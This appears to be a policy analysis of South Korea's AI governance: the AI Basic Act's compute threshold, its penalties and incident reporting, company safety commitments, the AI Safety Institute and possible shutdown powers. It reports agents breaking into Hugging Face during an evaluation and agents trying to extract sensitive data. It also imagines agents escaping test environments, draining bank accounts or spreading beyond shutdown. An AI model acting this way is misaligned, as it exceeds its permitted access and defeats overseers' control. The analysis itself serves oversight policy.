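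Seoul has strong reasons not to try. It would be asking two of its largest companies to give up sales in order to slow down their own customers. Micron would gain those customers, and others would invest in new suppliers to avoid depending on South Korea again. The country would also cut its own supply of AI processors, since the GPUs it plans to buy for the frontier project contain the same kind of memory.

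The United States could retaliate, too. On 16 November it announced that exporters need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in America, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using those chips through data centres abroad. South Korea is not on the list, but the United States could add it in a dispute. South Korea also relies on the United States for its defence. In Gan's game, a threat deters only if the country making it would be better off carrying it out when the time came, and South Korea probably would not be better off imposing a memory embargo.

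South Korea could more realistically set conditions on supply than impose an embargo. It could offer reliable deliveries in exchange for guaranteed access to processors and advanced models, so that it would be prepared for another export control like that of June 2026. It could also ask to see the results of safety tests on foreign models used in the country. The United States would have less reason to retaliate against such requests than against an embargo, though it could still refuse them.

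South Korea's sales records could also help verify an agreement. Each H100 processor contains 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so a country that declared 100,000 of them should have received about 8 million gigabytes. If the memory makers' records showed 10 million, inspectors would have reason to look for up to 25,000 more processors. Spare parts and faulty chips would explain some of the difference, and the records would miss memory made in China, so inspectors would need other evidence. They would also need to trace the memory through the companies that assemble the processors. But neither superpower could easily produce these figures alone, so supplying them would give South Korea a good claim to a seat on a council like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

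## What limits does South Korea already accept?

South Korea's government refuses to slow the training of AI models, but the country already accepts other limits. A law in force since January 2026 places duties on AI companies, two large Korean firms have promised not to build models whose risks they cannot contain, and a state institute tests models for safety. None of this gives anyone outside a company clear power to halt the training of a dangerous model.

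### What "speed responsibility" commits the government to

Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon calls his policy "speed responsibility" (속도책임). In the September post refusing to slow down, he wrote that a country does not have to choose between speed and safety, because speed makes it competitive and safety makes its progress last, 안 reports. He says developers should move as fast as they can, and technical and legal safeguards should speed up to match.

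Amodei also wants safeguards to keep up with capabilities, but he would do this by slowing model development. The difference matters most if safeguards fall behind anyway. Developers would then wait under Amodei's plan, but Bae hasn't said what Korean developers should do, so his policy does not yet commit anyone to holding a model back.

Of the promises he listed in the post, only preparing to enforce the AI Basic Act limits developers. The rest are further development: the sovereign foundation model project, the free chatbot for all residents, the security model and the frontier project, though the security model could also help defenders find flaws in their own systems.

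On 30 September Bae called for stronger safeguards against deepfakes, cyber threats and privacy breaches, according to OhmyNews. His examples did not include an AI system escaping its developer's control, which is Amodei's main fear. The next day the National AI Strategy Committee proposed strengthening verification and control faster while the country builds its own frontier models, 박 reports.

### The AI Basic Act

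The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act and its enforcement decree, which supplies many of the details, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law aims to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness, according to its first article in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers say 80 to 90% of the Act promotes industry rather than restricting it.

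The Act applies to companies that develop AI or offer services built on it. Their duties depend on the category of AI, and one service can fall into several categories.

| Kind of AI | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | AI that produces content such as text, images or video | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and label what it produces |
| High-impact | AI that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring and loans | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep records for five years |
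| Large-scale | AI trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also uses cutting-edge technology and could have a broad, serious effect on life, safety or basic rights | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system, and submit the results to the science minister |

The duties on large-scale AI in Article 32 are the most relevant to the debate over controlling the pace of AI development. They apply only if a model meets all three conditions, and they set no upper limit on training compute. A company whose model passes 10²⁶ FLOP must manage and report on its risks, but it may keep training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training at a hundredth of that amount.

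The ministry published guidelines on these duties on the day the Act took effect. They cover risk assessment, monitoring and accident response, but companies may treat them as a reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI*. The government's AI ethics principles of 21 August 2026 also set out shared values for anyone who develops or uses AI.

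The Act exempts AI for national defence and security, as CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* points out. A model the military built to find and exploit software flaws could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a bank's loan software.

#### Penalties and the grace period

The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a breach, and can fine it for disobeying. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Each team in the state competition uses about 1,000 chips, which cost about that much to rent for three hours. The maximum under the European Union's AI Act is €35 million.

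Even these penalties are mostly on hold. Before the Act took effect, companies asked the ministry to suspend the Act's duties. The ministry refused but promised flexible enforcement, according to Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). For at least a year, it will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) adds that the delay also covers corrective orders. Normal enforcement could begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest.

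An order to stop a breach could in principle do more than a fine. The ministry could act against a developer that had not assessed its model at all. It would have a harder case against one that had assessed a dangerous model, taken some precautions and submitted its report. The ministry would then have to show that the precautions broke the law, with no simple rule to cite.

The law's critics disagree about how strict it should be but make a similar complaint about its design. Lee, who wants higher penalties, argues that the required documents contain a lot about a company's procedures and little about whether the finished system is safe. ITIF, which wants lighter regulation, thinks that compute thresholds and reporting duties create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

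### Does any Korean model reach the threshold?

The threshold is a total for all of a model's training. Lee describes it as a number of operations per second, but that would be a measure of how fast a computer runs. A common estimate of the total is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and four more when training corrects the model. EXAONE 4.0, the model in Microsoft's study, has 32 billion parameters, and LG AI Research trained it on 14 trillion tokens:

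6 × 32 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about one thirty-seventh of the threshold. The same formula shows how much training text the larger models of August 2026 would have needed to reach it.

| Model | Parameters in the calculation | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion (all) | 22 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 692 billion (all) | 24 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion (all) | 53 trillion |
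| Motif 3 | 13 billion (those it uses at a time) | About 1,300 trillion |

The total counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token, so the last row is the right one for Motif 3, which is far below the threshold. The first two rows give the smallest amount of text that could be enough to reach the threshold. If K-EXAONE 2.0 uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, it would need 220 trillion tokens to reach it.

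The number of chips offers a second check. In the first half of 2026 each team had 768 B200 processors, each capable of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they ran at 40% of that speed for six months, or 15.8 million seconds, without a break:

768 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15.8 million ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A team would have used about a ninth of the computation needed to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. With 1,000 chips, it would need three and a half years to reach the threshold, or nearly two if less precise arithmetic doubled the speed. A company with many more chips of its own could reach it sooner, but probably no Korean model has done so. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry believed in September 2025 that no foreign model had either, but expected that some would.

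If training starts soon after the frontier project begins in March 2027, a Korean model could come under Article 32 in the second half of that year, possibly after the grace period has ended. The project's 10,000 Vera Rubin processors would reach the threshold in about 130 days even if they were no faster than B200s.

A Korean model could also become dangerous without reaching the threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2028, which one team's 768 chips could supply in six months. The law would impose fewer requirements on the Korean developer than on the foreign company that had built an equally capable model two years earlier.

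Choi Dae-seon, who heads Soongsil University's AI safety centre, said at the committee's seminar on 1 October that the Act's categories, including the one based on compute, are not enough to manage frontier models that are quickly becoming more general and less predictable, 서 reports. The compute threshold may change, because a study group that the ministry set up in March 2026 is reviewing the Act. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, expects the group to consider whether compute is still the right measure.

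### Reporting accidents

BSA described the group's work in comments on a draft ministry notice about how companies must carry out Article 32. The draft would require a company to report a safety accident in three stages:

1. Within 24 hours of learning of the accident, it tells the ministry what has happened.
2. Within 7 days of that report, it describes its first response.
3. Within 15 days of the first report, it explains the cause, the damage, how it removed the remaining risk and how it will prevent a repetition.

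The first deadline is short by international standards. BSA notes that California allows 15 days for most critical incidents and requires a report within 24 hours only if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union also allows 15 days for most serious incidents, but only two days for widespread violations or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the review is over. It also objected that the draft does not define an accident clearly enough. If every harmful or inaccurate answer counted, companies would file many trivial reports and might look for fewer risks so that they have less to report. BSA's members would have to obey the rules, so its view calls for some caution. But the objection is sound, and a clearer definition would also help the ministry.

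The draft also assigns responsibility poorly when one company builds on another's model, because it counts fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) toward the training total. Suppose a foreign developer publishes a model trained with 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Korean company fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. If the model also meets the other conditions, the Korean company has to assess risks from the original training, which it never saw, while the original developer has no duties under Article 32. BSA wants each company to answer only for the risks it can know about and control. That would be fairer to the Korean company, but the rule would then not cover the original training unless the ministry also changed the threshold.

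Ha Min-hoe points out in her Newspim column that the reporting duty covers only the largest models. Most of the agents that Koreans use are smaller. An agent could empty a customer's bank account without its developer having to report anything under Article 32, although other laws might apply.

### What Naver and Samsung promised in Seoul

South Korea hosted an international AI summit in May 2024, where governments issued the Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Sixteen companies, including two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the time.

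Each signatory promised to set a level above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish how it would keep them below that level. If it could not, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". This goes further than the AI Basic Act because it covers development as well as release. A Korean company that keeps the promise would have to stop training a dangerous model even if its competitors carried on. Bae rejects this kind of unilateral restraint for the country as a whole.

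But each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether it has reached that limit, and no outside body can penalise a company that breaks its commitment. In a safety framework published in June 2024, Naver said it would assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if a system's capability had grown sixfold. The framework mainly covers whether to release a system, with less on when Naver would stop developing one.

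The promise also doesn't cover the Korean developers that matter most now. Naver is out of the state competition, and neither the three companies still in it nor Motif were among the sixteen signatories. The government could ask whoever wins the frontier project to make the same promise, since that company will have far more computing power than any Korean developer had in 2024.

### What the Korea AI Safety Institute can do

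The government set up the Korea AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within ETRI, a state electronics and telecommunications research institute. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act now provides for it. Before the Act took effect, CSIS reported that the institute had only 14 staff to evaluate models, study policy, develop technology, set standards and cooperate with other countries. CSIS doubted that so few people could also look closely at threats to national security.

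Much of the institute's work has focused on agents. Its joint tests with Singapore covered everyday tasks such as making payments and writing, according to Newspim. It also built a social network used only by agents and ran attacks there on five Korean and foreign models. The agents did not act together, but some tried to extract sensitive information. The absence of collective behaviour is only mildly reassuring, because a small experiment may not reproduce what happens among as many agents as the 1,200 or so that took part in the exchanges before the attack on Hugging Face.

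An agreement with Canada provides for sharing evaluation methods and for joint red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Such agreements spare a small institute from having to invent every test itself, and could give it access to tests of foreign models that Koreans use.

The institute is a research body and cannot make developers submit a model or hold one back. Its guide to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is likewise offered for information and research, with a warning that it does not represent an official view. Under the Act, developers of large-scale models carry out their own assessments and must submit the results to the science minister. The minister could ask the institute to check an assessment, but the institute has only 14 people, so a thorough check would take time.

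### Can limits on release and use replace slower training?

Several people in the pace-control debate would let research continue but tighten the rules when a model reaches the public. In an interview for *"200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까* (김, 2026), Park Ji-hwan, who heads the Korean company ThinkforBL, compared AI to cars. Manufacturers build cars that can exceed 200 km/h, but drivers on public roads must obey limits of 80 or 100. In his view, society should likewise decide separately how capable AI may become and where people may use it.

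The comparison works well for many services. SK Telecom is preparing agents that can book a hospital appointment. Kim Ji-hoon, who runs its AI business, said the company is considering which tasks an agent may do alone and which need the user's approval. Such a rule reduces accidents with money and personal data without slowing research.

It works less well for the most capable models. A car on a test track does not leave the track by itself, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any rule about release or public use would have applied. Park also mentioned that some vans have a built-in limiter, which restricts what the vehicle can do wherever it is. The AI equivalent would be a limit on the model itself.

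Yoo Chang-dong of KAIST proposes that companies check a product's safety before release and adjust the pace of release to the results. He thinks it would be hard to slow research inside companies while foreign rivals continue. His proposal restrains companies only if a bad result delays the product. If a company may publish the result and release the model anyway, the check only informs users of the danger. For open-weight models, the check has to happen before the company publishes the weights.

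#### Testing models at home

At the October seminar, Lee Han-ul of the AI security company AIM Intelligence said South Korea should develop the ability to evaluate and control models independently while pursuing international cooperation. His company could benefit from this, but the country does need the ability. Without it, the government would have to rely on what developers and foreign institutes choose to disclose, including about foreign models whose development it cannot slow.

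An evaluator without the power to stop a model cannot restrain a developer that ignores its results, but others can act on them. A bank could refuse to connect a risky agent to its accounts, and a ministry could refuse to buy it. Ha Min-hoe wants public bodies to buy only agents that have passed a safety check, which would create a market for Korean testers and burden companies less than a general rule. State agencies already have to give priority to high-impact AI products that have been assessed for their effects on basic rights, and Shin & Kim reported in May 2026 on a new procedure for confirming which AI products qualify for priority in public purchasing. Neither measure would affect a developer that does not sell to the state, or a model still in training.

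#### Learning from near misses

Ha also wants accident reporting to cover agents and to include near misses, which are dangerous events that happened to cause no harm. Her model is aviation, where people report such events voluntarily and without fear of punishment so that others can fix the problem before it kills someone. If an agent tried to leave its test environment and failed, every other developer using the same setup could learn about the danger from a report.

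This would not stop a model either. But a regulator deciding when to stop one needs evidence before the first disaster, and companies are unlikely to volunteer it if every report could lead to a fine. The government would have to keep the protection narrow so that a company could not avoid responsibility for actual damage by reporting it as a near miss.

Shin Jeong-kyu, head of the AI infrastructure company Lablup, is pessimistic about all such measures. He told 김 that nobody will slow down and that at least one major accident will happen despite any precautions companies take. He can only hope it will not be catastrophic. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether someone can shut a system down quickly once the accident begins.

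#### Who could stop a model?

A bill in the US House of Representatives would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the government order a shutdown in an emergency, according to Newspim. South Korea's AI Basic Act has no comparable emergency power. Ha points out that a shutdown power works reliably while a model runs on its developer's servers, but does little against a model that anyone can download or agents that have spread to other systems. South Korea would therefore need to combine a shutdown power with a rule on publishing model weights.

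The government could obtain some of this power without a new law, because it pays for much of the computing. It already decides which teams keep their chips in the state competition, and it plans to become a shareholder in the frontier project. It could make its funding conditional on the institute testing models during training and before release, and on developers agreeing to stop if the results are bad enough. A company that refused could still train a model with its own money, but without the project's 10,000 processors.
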